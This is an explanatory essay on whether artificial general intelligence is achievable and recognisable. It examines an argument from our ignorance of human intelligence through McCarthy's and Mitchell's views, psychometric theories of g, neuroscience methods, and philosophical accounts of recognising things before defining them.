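# Whether artificial general intelligence is achievable, and what our ignorance of human intelligence implies for recognising and predicting it

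## The question and the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do, such as reading, planning, doing sums, holding a conversation and learning an unfamiliar job. Leading AI companies have made it their main goal. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine can exist, whether one already does and, if not, when to expect one.

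One argument about artificial general intelligence is that nobody can adequately explain human intelligence, so we would not recognise general intelligence in a machine. On this view, anyone who confidently predicts its arrival, or declares it impossible, is claiming knowledge that nobody has. The argument contains several claims, and the best-known writers associated with it hold only some of them.

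The ambition to build artificial general intelligence is as old as the field of AI, but the phrase is more recent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and reports that Shane Legg, one of its own co-authors, came up with it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls that the phrase caught on among researchers who felt that projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed the field too far.

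The word "cognitive" leaves out physical work, which the pioneers of AI had meant to include. Mitchell (2024), in an essay for *Science*, says researchers narrowed the goal after finding that beating people at chess is much easier than building a robot to fold laundry. Definitions still differ. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more demanding because the machine must outperform people, but less demanding because only work with economic value counts.

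Natural intelligence here means the intelligence of humans and other animals, as psychologists and neuroscientists study it. A human-level machine is one that matches human performance on a stated range of tasks, whether or not it works internally as people do.

### Breadth and level

A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any human being but can do almost nothing else. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could not have played a hand of cards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that both kinds of machine are superhuman, but only within a very narrow range of tasks. An ordinary person multiplies slowly and plays chess badly, but can also follow a film, write a letter of complaint, plan a journey and learn a new card game in an evening. The person is worse than each machine at its own task but can do far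 more kinds of task, and making the calculator faster would not reduce that difference in breadth.

A system can also be broad and weak. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, put the chatbots of 2023 in this category. They judged ChatGPT and its rivals competent at short essays and simple programming, but only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human at most tasks. Their grid has two columns for breadth, narrow and general, and six rows for performance level. The upper rows begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and the top row is for systems that exceed all humans. A calculator is in the bottom row, despite its skill at arithmetic, because they do not count it as AI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that two columns make breadth a yes-or-no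 property, and they propose five degrees instead.

The meaning of "human-level" depends not only on the tasks but also on which people the machine is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is judged against that of people fluent in English. By that standard, a person who speaks one language and knows one trade would probably fall short of "competent" at most tasks. Burnell and colleagues choose a less demanding comparison, with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They propose testing the machine and the people on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting where the machine falls in the human range on each. A machine above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample on each faculty.

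### Three questions

Writers on AGI move easily between asking whether it can exist, whether we would recognise it, and whether we can say when it will come. An answer to one of these questions seldom settles the others.

People could dismiss a machine that has general intelligence as an elaborate trick, or be impressed by one that lacks it. Recognition here means judging with good reason that a particular system has general intelligence, so a lucky guess does not count. The problem is no longer hypothetical. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a 2026 *Nature* comment in which four academics argued that generally intelligent machines already exist. That September, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI "has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that he named neither a definition nor a test.

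Being able to recognise something also doesn't let us predict when it will arrive. Mathematicians knew for more than three centuries what would count as a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but none could have said when someone would find one.

Some people object to the question of whether artificial general intelligence can exist. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She says different problems call for different abilities, and these abilities interfere with each other. In her example, what makes young children fast, flexible learners also makes them poor long-term planners. If she is right, one can still ask what a machine can do and when it will do more, but only for each ability separately.

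### The argument in five steps

1. We lack an adequate account of human intelligence.
2. Recognising AGI requires such an account.
3. So we could not recognise AGI.
4. A forecast requires knowing what must be built, or at least what would count as success.
5. So confident forecasts of AGI are unwarranted.

An account of intelligence is an explanation of what produces intelligent behaviour. Step 1 concerns only this explanation. A dictionary can define intelligence, and a psychologist can rank people by their test scores, without such an explanation. The existence of good IQ tests therefore does not by itself contradict Step 1.

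Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 5 is a little more complicated, because under step 4 a forecaster could proceed in two ways. If she knew what had to be built, she could estimate the work remaining, roughly as an engineer does for a bridge. Step 1 rules this out, provided that building AGI means reproducing something close to human intelligence. If she knew only what success would look like, she could still track how quickly machines were approaching it. Step 3 rules this out. So if step 2 is false, the case against forecasts must rest on a stricter version of step 4, which requires the forecaster to know what must be built even if she knows what success would look like.

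If the argument works, it counts equally against confident predictions that AGI will arrive soon and confident predictions that it never will. Suppose one person gives a 95 per cent chance to AGI before 2030 and another gives the same chance to its never arriving. Both need to know what AGI would require, and the second also needs to know that nobody will ever supply it. The argument does not count against someone who spreads her probability thinly over the next hundred years, or who says she has no idea. None of the five steps implies that AGI is impossible.

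### McCarthy's version

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave one of the plainest statements of the ignorance behind step 1. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), which he deposited as a preprint in February 1998 and was still revising nine years later, McCarthy answers the questions of an imaginary layman. He calls intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". When the layman asks for a solid definition that does not refer back to human intelligence, McCarthy replies that there isn't one yet, because "we cannot yet characterize in general" which computational procedures we want to call intelligent. He says that we understand some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others, and that the cognitive sciences have not determined exactly what the human abilities are.

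Whenever people do better than computers at some task, or computers need a great deal of computation to keep up, McCarthy concludes that the programmers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His example is chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting computation for understanding. He complains that it was as if geneticists after 1910 had started racing their fruit flies and breeding for winners.

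So McCarthy asserts step 1, though he thinks our ignorance is partial. He does not go on to steps 2 and 3. He thinks a machine that could pass as human with a knowledgeable observer, the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, "should certainly be considered intelligent". A machine that failed might still be intelligent. He specifies a knowledgeable observer because a rather dumb program can fool some people. He also treats intelligence as a matter of degree, and calls a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performs impressively with only the mechanisms we already understand.

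McCarthy writes that most AI researchers believe the field needs new fundamental ideas, and that nobody can therefore predict when machines will reach human level. This is step 5, and he reaches it through the stricter version of step 4, which holds that we cannot predict when someone will have an idea that no one has had yet. His reasoning does not depend on whether we would recognise human-level intelligence in a machine. He did expect machines to reach that level eventually. A general article from the Stanford AI Laboratory (1973), which McCarthy directed, had already expressed both views. It reports that most workers in the field think computers will be able to carry out any intellectual process now done by humans, and that almost all of them think some fundamental discoveries must come first.

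### Mitchell's version

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) opens with companies' and newspapers' failed promises of self-driving cars for 2020, then reviews the field's earlier "springs" of optimism and money and the "winters" that followed them. Mitchell argues that one reason for this cycle is our limited understanding of intelligence itself. She identifies four fallacies that contribute to the cycle.

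One is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every impressive program is progress towards general intelligence. Commentators called Deep Blue a first step, IBM said the same of its Watson system, and others said something similar of the language model GPT-3. Mitchell borrows the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's reply that such claims are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. In the terms used above, a program can gain in level without gaining in breadth.

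People also wrongly assume that what is easy or hard for them is easy or hard for machines. Computers mastered chess while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child stayed out of reach, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He argued that evolution has had a very long time to perfect our seeing and moving, and that we do both without noticing the effort. People who judge how far away AGI is by what feels difficult will therefore misjudge it.

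Of Mitchell's four fallacies, "wishful mnemonics" bears most directly on recognising general intelligence. She takes the phrase from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 mocked colleagues for labelling part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" instead and see if they could convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell extends the complaint to tests. Researchers name a benchmark after reading comprehension, a program outscores human volunteers on it, and newspapers report that computers read better than people, even though the program may have picked up statistical shortcuts in the questions.

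The fourth and last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body, emotion and social life, and doubts that a machine can have "pure" intelligence without these. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which she had counted the belief in pure intelligence as a fifth fallacy. In the paper she discusses it under the fourth.

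Mitchell asserts step 1 outright in her 2021 paper. She also supports step 5, but nearly all the forecasts she attacks predict that AGI will arrive soon, and she argues that particular mistakes have made people overconfident, not that no confident forecast could be justified. On recognition, she asks how we can assess actual progress towards human-level AI, leaves the question open, and says that a better science of intelligence would help. Millhouse and colleagues similarly say that without an appreciation of what intelligence is, "it is harder to develop appropriate metrics", which is a much weaker claim than the "requires" in step 2.

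Mitchell is firmer about forecasting in the *Science* essay. She writes that cognitive science has no rigorous definition of general intelligence and no consensus on how far humans or any other system can have it. Intuition has been a poor substitute. Scholars once predicted that a machine would need general human-level intelligence to win at chess, translate or hold a conversation, and they were wrong each time. She compares people who study AGI to astrobiologists, who make predictions about life on other planets without having seen any. She concludes that predictions about something that "might not even exist" will require "theories grounded in general principles". This is very nearly step 4, and unlike her 2021 examples, it counts as much against confident claims that AGI will never be achieved as against confident claims that it will.

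Neither McCarthy nor Mitchell says that we could not recognise AGI. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and the chip company AMD, comes closer to saying so. "Because the goal is so poorly defined," he told Science News in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, there is no roadmap for reaching it, "nor reliable way to identify it." But his reason is the lack of a definition, which a committee could in principle supply quickly, while the argument rests on the lack of an explanation of human intelligence.

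Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, design their tests even though they grant that many debates about human cognition remain unsettled. The tests score what a system can accomplish and ignore how it does it. If step 2 is true, the researchers could not tell from any set of scores on those tests that they had found AGI.

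## What is known about human intelligence

Psychologists have measured intelligence for more than a century. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, report that test scores predict school results, job performance, health and length of life. They also call our understanding of intelligence "itself incomplete". Step 1 of the argument, that we lack an adequate account of human intelligence, depends on how much of this predictive success anyone can explain.

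### Extracting g from test scores

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at mental rotation, or picturing how a shape would look if turned round. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

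Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g, accounts for all the correlations. The g factor is the statistical factor that summarises them, and three tests are enough to extract one. Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with rotation, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with rotation. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings.

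To find the loading of vocabulary, multiply its two correlations and divide by the third. The loadings of arithmetic and rotation cancel out, which leaves the square of the loading we want:

0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

Vocabulary therefore has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.56 ÷ 0.8 = 0.7, and rotation 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that g accounts for, which here is 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about half on average. This is realistic, as Kovacs and Conway give 40 to 50 per cent as the usual figure for large and varied sets of tests.

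Three loadings can be adjusted to fit almost any three positive correlations, so finding loadings that fit isn't evidence that g exists. With four tests, the model has to fit six correlations using only four loadings, so it can fail. If we add a reading test with a loading of 0.5 to the other three, the model predicts that it will correlate 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with rotation. Real reading tests correlate more strongly with vocabulary than a single shared factor allows, because both are verbal.

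In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to do without g and proposed seven separate "primary mental abilities". But these abilities also correlated with one another. Most later models therefore have group factors for similar tests and a general factor above them.

Spearman discovered that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another. Kovacs and Conway point out that whenever all the correlations in a set of measurements are positive, factor analysis can extract one general factor that correlates positively with every measurement. This is a theorem, so the general factor was not a further empirical discovery.

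Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates "psychometric g", the statistical summary of test scores, from "psychological g", a real capacity in the mind that causes the scores to correlate. Psychometric g is very stable. The g factors obtained from different, independently built sets of tests have correlated above 0.95 with each other. Whether psychological g exists is much less certain.

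### Four explanations of the same correlations

If g has a common cause, researchers should be able to identify it, but no candidate has won general acceptance. Spearman suggested mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of mental processing, the efficiency of nerve transmission, brain size and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Several of these correlate with test scores. The condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, is one of the more promising candidates, but Kovacs and Conway say it explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in g.

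In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could appear without any common cause. He supposed that the mind contains a huge number of small independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap.

The three correlations from the example fit this theory exactly. From a pool of 10,000 equally important elements, vocabulary might draw on 6,400, arithmetic on 4,900 and rotation on 3,600. By chance, about 49 per cent of vocabulary's elements, or 3,136, will also belong to arithmetic. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two sample sizes, which is 3,136 ÷ 5,600, or 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.48 for vocabulary and rotation and 0.42 for arithmetic and rotation. A psychologist who saw only the scores would again extract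 loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, replaces Thomson's unidentified bonds with processes that psychologists have studied in experiments on working memory. Some are general, such as keeping one's attention on the goal of a task, while others are specific to one kind of material, such as verbal or spatial. All tests correlate positively because the general processes are needed so often. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain that tests of the same kind form clusters because they also share specific processes.

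According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, however, no single process is required by every item on every test. Three tests can correlate this well without any element common to all of them. For example, vocabulary and arithmetic could share 5,320 elements, vocabulary and rotation 4,320, and arithmetic and rotation 3,591, with no element belonging to all three tests. If vocabulary also had 360 elements of its own, arithmetic 114 and rotation 189, the correlations would still be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

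Process overlap theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a person can make up for a weak verbal process with another verbal process, but not for a weak general process with another general one. Someone who keeps forgetting the instructions will do badly on rotation problems however well she can picture the shapes. If she had a 90 per cent chance of managing the spatial part and a 50 per cent chance of remembering the instructions, her chance of a correct answer would be 45 per cent.

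The remaining explanation comes from ecology. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), imagine a researcher who measures the water quality, plants and animals of several small lakes and finds that lakes that are good in one respect tend to be good in the others. She could extract a g factor for lakes. But a biologist would first look at how the parts of a lake affect one another, rather than assume that good lakes have more of some hidden energy.

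Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that mental abilities develop in a similar way, by helping each other to grow. They call this mutualism. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies help her make more efficient use of her memory. Their model borrows an equation from population biology. If xᵢ is the level of one ability, it changes over time like this:

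dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The first term describes growth that speeds up and then levels off. Here aᵢ sets the rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the ceiling that the ability would reach without help. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus a fraction of every other ability. Adult abilities will therefore correlate even if the ceilings are completely independent, so that a child with a high ceiling for vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to have a high ceiling for rotation. If the ceilings vary equally and the strength of mutual help is 0.26 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.19 between vocabulary and rotation, and 0.14 between arithmetic and rotation, the correlations are again 0.56, 0.48 and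 0.42, to two decimal places.

### Evidence that could separate them

More factor analysis of test scores won't decide between the theories, so any evidence that does has to come from elsewhere. Kovacs and Conway cite a 2009 mathematical result that there is "no statistical means of distinguishing" a sampling model from one with a real g. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) reports something similar for mutualism. If every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model implies exactly the same pattern of scores as a single common cause with equal loadings.

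A brain injury can impair a person's spatial abilities and spare her verbal ones, and a different injury can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway consider this strong evidence against a single ability that people use for everything, since damage to it should impair both. But Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of g, used the same kind of case against Thomson. They argued that if every test draws on thousands of elements, an injury should lower all the scores together. Defenders of g can reply that the injury damaged some narrower ability and left g intact. Injuries with such selective effects therefore count against the simplest versions of both theories, but more elaborate versions, including process overlap theory, can accommodate them.

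The history of IQ scores is also hard to reconcile with a single general ability. Average scores rose for much of the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing abstract patterns, rose by up to 15 points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. A rise in general ability should have improved all of these. Some defenders of g reply that the Flynn effect has nothing to do with g, but Kovacs and Conway call this conclusion controversial.

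Sampling theories imply that the correlations between tests would vanish if each test measured only one thing. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that anyone could make such tests. Jensen and Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should draw on few elements. They also noted that repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating it backwards, even though the tasks are so similar.

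Mutualism is the easiest theory to test in children. If abilities become correlated because they help one another develop, the correlations should be weak at first and grow with age. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was incorrect. A more direct test would be to train one ability in a random half of a large group of children and track the whole group's other abilities for several years. Mutualism predicts that these other abilities will grow a little faster in the trained children, whereas a fixed common cause gives no reason to expect this. Training one ability usually does little for the rest, but the model needs only small effects, so a disappointing result from a small study would be only weak evidence against it.

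Van der Maas and colleagues suspect that all these explanations are partly right. Their 2017 paper combines them in one network, where abilities help each other grow, tests draw on several abilities at once, and working memory has more connections than most other abilities. This seems plausible, but a theory with so many parts can fit a lot of evidence, so disproving it would take more evidence.

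Even if one of these theories were clearly confirmed, much of human intelligence would remain unexplained, because all of them are about why people differ. Kovacs and Conway remark that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but would have no g, since there would be nobody to compare her with. Jensen himself denied that g is a mental process. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that you can learn that training explains much of the difference between strong and weak chess players and still have little idea how anyone chooses a move. Step 1 concerns what produces intelligent behaviour, which the research on g was not designed to explain.

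### A classification of abilities

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) scheme, which some AI researchers now apply to machines, has the same limitation. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which depends on what they have learned. Fluid ability declines with age while crystallised ability grows. John Horn developed the distinction further, and in 1993 John Carroll published a large survey of earlier factor analyses. He arranged the abilities in three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid and crystallised intelligence below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

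The scheme helps test designers see which abilities their tests have missed. But it only classifies abilities and does not explain them. A psychologist can use it to report that a child has high fluid ability and a poor vocabulary without knowing how the child solves problems. Linnaeus similarly classified thousands of plants and animals more than a century before Darwin explained why they fall into groups.

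### What neuroscience has explained

Studying the brain directly might explain how the child does it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience are good enough for this by applying them to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely.

The device was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as if it were an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They recorded every transistor while each game started up.

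They knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with a few small circuits, and moves on to the next. The circuits that add are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students routinely learn all this.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after an injury, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were essential to only one game, because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, which happened to matter when that game was starting and not the others. If researchers had seen the same result in an animal, they might have concluded that the injured part was specialised for the one behaviour that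 was lost.

Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The switching of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as the firing of neurons in the visual system might, but these transistors had no direct role in setting that brightness. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of whole areas, they found rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the chip's work. A method for working out which areas influence which found some real connections and missed others. A statistical summary of all the activity did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but none of these methods produced anything close to the student's description.

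Jonas and Kording admit that a brain is not a processor. They also used fairly classic methods, and they say they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Brain areas may also be more specialised than the areas of a chip. But the chip should have been much easier to understand than a brain. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It is free of random noise, and the researchers had a complete record of what it did. So the experiment is strong evidence that collecting more data will not be enough on its own, though it doesn't prove that neuroscientists are wrong about the brain.

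The chip's wiring diagram did make a perfect simulation possible, because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Since 1986, biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. They have used it to trace circuits such as the one that makes the worm back away from a touch. But the diagram does not show how strong the connections are, and worm neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside those connections. In 2023 a Princeton group led by Andrew Leifer stimulated the worm's neurons one by one while recording the others, and found that signals did not spread as one would predict from the anatomy alone.

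In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a computer model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. By activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons, they correctly identified neurons that real flies need to begin feeding. This is impressive for such a crude model, but feeding is only one behaviour and a relatively direct response to taste. Simulating it also does not explain how the fly's brain is organised. Someone could in principle copy an entire human brain into a computer and still know as little about how it thinks as Jonas and Kording's methods revealed about the chip.

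### Whether people have general intelligence at all

Some psychologists think that intelligence researchers have been looking for the wrong thing. Howard Gardner argues for several intelligences, including musical, interpersonal, spatial and linguistic. Correlations between these abilities would show only that they don't develop independently. This would not by itself refute Gardner, because in the mutualism model separate abilities become correlated without a single underlying ability.

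Alison Gopnik's objection, that different abilities get in one another's way, is also compatible with the positive manifold, because her example compares children with adults, while the manifold is a pattern among individuals who take the same tests. Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts the tests themselves, which he thinks mostly reflect what a culture currently values and teaches. He told Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which would have been out of reach a few hundred years ago, but that this does not make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

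A more public argument took place in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. His examples included chess, which he said people play badly because they cannot remember enough positions to search through the possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

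Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he claimed that the brain is general in principle because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He compared it to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He was impressed that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, invented chess in the first place and went on to build 747s.

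LeCun and three co-authors responded two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is "actually any good at chess", and answer that he is good for a human, but that ordinary computers can easily be programmed to play far better. They doubt it is obvious that the brain is roughly a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, its memory, time and attention are limited, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think we fail to notice this because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

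Neither standard is useful here. Hassabis's is too easy to meet. With enough extra memory and the right program, an Atari's processor could compute anything computable, but nobody thinks the Atari was intelligent. LeCun's is too demanding, because no finite brain or machine could handle more than a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The usual definitions of AGI set a standard in between, and neither man denies that people meet it. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that humans can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things".

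Krakauer points out that general intelligence (g) in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to the number of abilities. A species could have a thousand excellent abilities and no g if those abilities varied independently. It could also have a strong g with only ten weak abilities, provided that individuals who were better at one were also better at the rest. So even conclusive proof that there is no psychological g would not show that people lack the breadth of ability that AGI researchers want to reproduce.

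No account of human intelligence both explains how people think and has the general agreement of researchers. If an adequate account must do both, Step 1 is true. But our ignorance is only partial, as McCarthy thought. Psychologists can measure differences in ability well enough to make useful predictions about people they have never met, and experiments on working memory have identified some of the processes involved in thinking.

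## Whether something can be recognised before it is understood

Step 2 of the argument is that recognising AGI requires an account of human intelligence. One could defend this with a general rule that nobody can recognise a thing without first knowing what it is. But if that rule were true, anyone who didn't know what something was could never find out, because she would not recognise the answer.

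### Meno's paradox

Plato's *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924) contains the classic statement of this problem. Meno has failed several times to tell Socrates what virtue is. Socrates does not know either, but offers to keep looking. Meno asks how he can look for "a thing of whose nature you know nothing at all". Even if Socrates happened upon it, he asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?"

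According to a review of the philosopher Gail Fine's book *The Possibility of Inquiry* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Meno's question is fair if Socrates's mind is completely blank on the subject. Someone who had no idea where a friend lived, and no idea how to find out, could walk past the house without realising it. But people are rarely that ignorant. They may have forgotten the address and still remember a green door opposite a church. Fine thinks this was Plato's own answer, and that for him true beliefs are enough to begin a search even if they fall short of knowledge. The reviewer doubts that Plato's answer was so simple, because Meno seems to have already known the difference between knowledge and true belief. Even if the reviewer is right about Plato, the answer is still a good one.

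In a demonstration, Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy suggests four feet, which gives an area of 16 square feet, and then three feet, which gives 9. With some prompting he arrives at the diagonal of the original square, which gives 8. The boy did not know the answer at first, but he knew that the new square's area had to be 8 square feet, so he could reject two wrong answers and recognise the right one. Meno has no test this definite for a theory of virtue.

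### The Socratic fallacy

Socrates wants more than a dictionary definition of reverence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, his definition would have to cover every reverent act, exclude everything else, and explain what makes an act reverent. "What all the gods love" might pick out the right acts, but it would still fail because it doesn't explain what makes them reverent. Step 2 similarly requires an account of intelligence to explain intelligence, not merely define it.

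In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of what philosophers now call the Socratic fallacy. David Wolfsdorf (2004) quotes the charge in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*. As Geach reads him, Socrates believes that you can't know that an act is reverent unless you can define reverence, and that you can't arrive at a definition by looking at examples. Anyone who believes both has no way to start looking for a definition. Geach thought the first belief was false. He wrote that we "know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use, and that a set of examples is sometimes more useful than a formal definition.

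Geach did require that people broadly agree on the examples or agree on a definition, so that they can use the examples to find a definition or the definition to judge the examples. If they agree on neither, their discussion is futile, because they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word. Arguments about AGI sometimes come close to this, when people disagree about both the definition and whether today's chatbots meet it. But nearly everyone in these arguments accepts that an ordinary adult has the breadth of ability in question and that a pocket calculator does not, so they have some agreed examples to start from.

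Several scholars, including Gregory Vlastos and Gerasimos Santas, reply that Socrates demanded a definition only for hard cases. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, a man is prosecuting his father for murder over the death of a hired labourer. His relatives call the prosecution unholy, but he claims to know that it is holy, so Socrates asks him what holiness is. On this reading, people can recognise ordinary cases without a definition, and only someone who claims to rule on controversial ones needs one.

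Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates did make the stronger demand, at least in ethics. Most Greeks assumed that harming one's enemies was clearly just, but Socrates argues in the *Republic* that it is never just to harm anyone. So even examples that seem obvious may be wrong. Wolfsdorf also cites a passage in which Socrates says people settle disagreements about number by arithmetic, about size by measuring and about weight by weighing, but have no such procedure for right and wrong. A definition would give them a standard for settling those disagreements.

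In *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998), William Prior argues that Socrates commits no fallacy, because Plato counted a belief as knowledge only if the believer could explain it. An inquirer can still start from supposed examples if she is reasonably confident that some of them are genuine. Once she has found what the genuine ones have in common, she can discard the rest.

Prior defends Socrates by setting a very high standard for knowledge. Recognising AGI, in the sense used here, requires only good reason to judge that a system has general intelligence. If, as Prior allows, we can be reasonably confident about an example before we have a definition, then we can also recognise general intelligence before we can define it.

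### Water and gold

People valued gold for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. Chemists now define it as the element whose atoms have 79 protons. Ancient goldsmiths had no such definition, but they had paradigm cases, which are samples that everyone accepts as gold, such as the coins in a royal treasury. They also had reliable signs, because gold flattens under a hammer and does not tarnish. Physicists can now explain both properties from the behaviour of gold's electrons, but a goldsmith could test a ring without that explanation.

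In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Hilary Putnam (1975) describes how people can use a sample to name a substance before they understand what it is. Someone points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water. The word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of what people have been calling water, even if nobody yet knows what makes two liquids the same. If the glass turns out to contain gin, people drop the example. Putnam says that establishing that two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of scientific work, and that later work can overturn even the most certain verdict.

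He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that its rivers and seas contain XYZ, a different substance that tastes like water and quenches thirst. An English traveller who landed there in 1750 would have called it water. He would have been wrong, and no chemist of the time could have corrected him. In this respect the example favours step 2. If two kinds of thing share every sign anyone knows how to check, people cannot tell them apart until they learn more about what each one is.

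Fool's gold, or iron pyrites, fooled people more briefly. In a passage from *Naming and Necessity* reproduced by the University of Vermont, Saul Kripke says that something can have all the features by which we first identified gold and still not be gold. He adds that real tigers might turn out to have none of the features by which we first identified tigers. A sign is therefore not a definition, even if it has never failed. Yellowness is part of what Putnam calls the stereotype of gold, but according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, it is not part of the definition.

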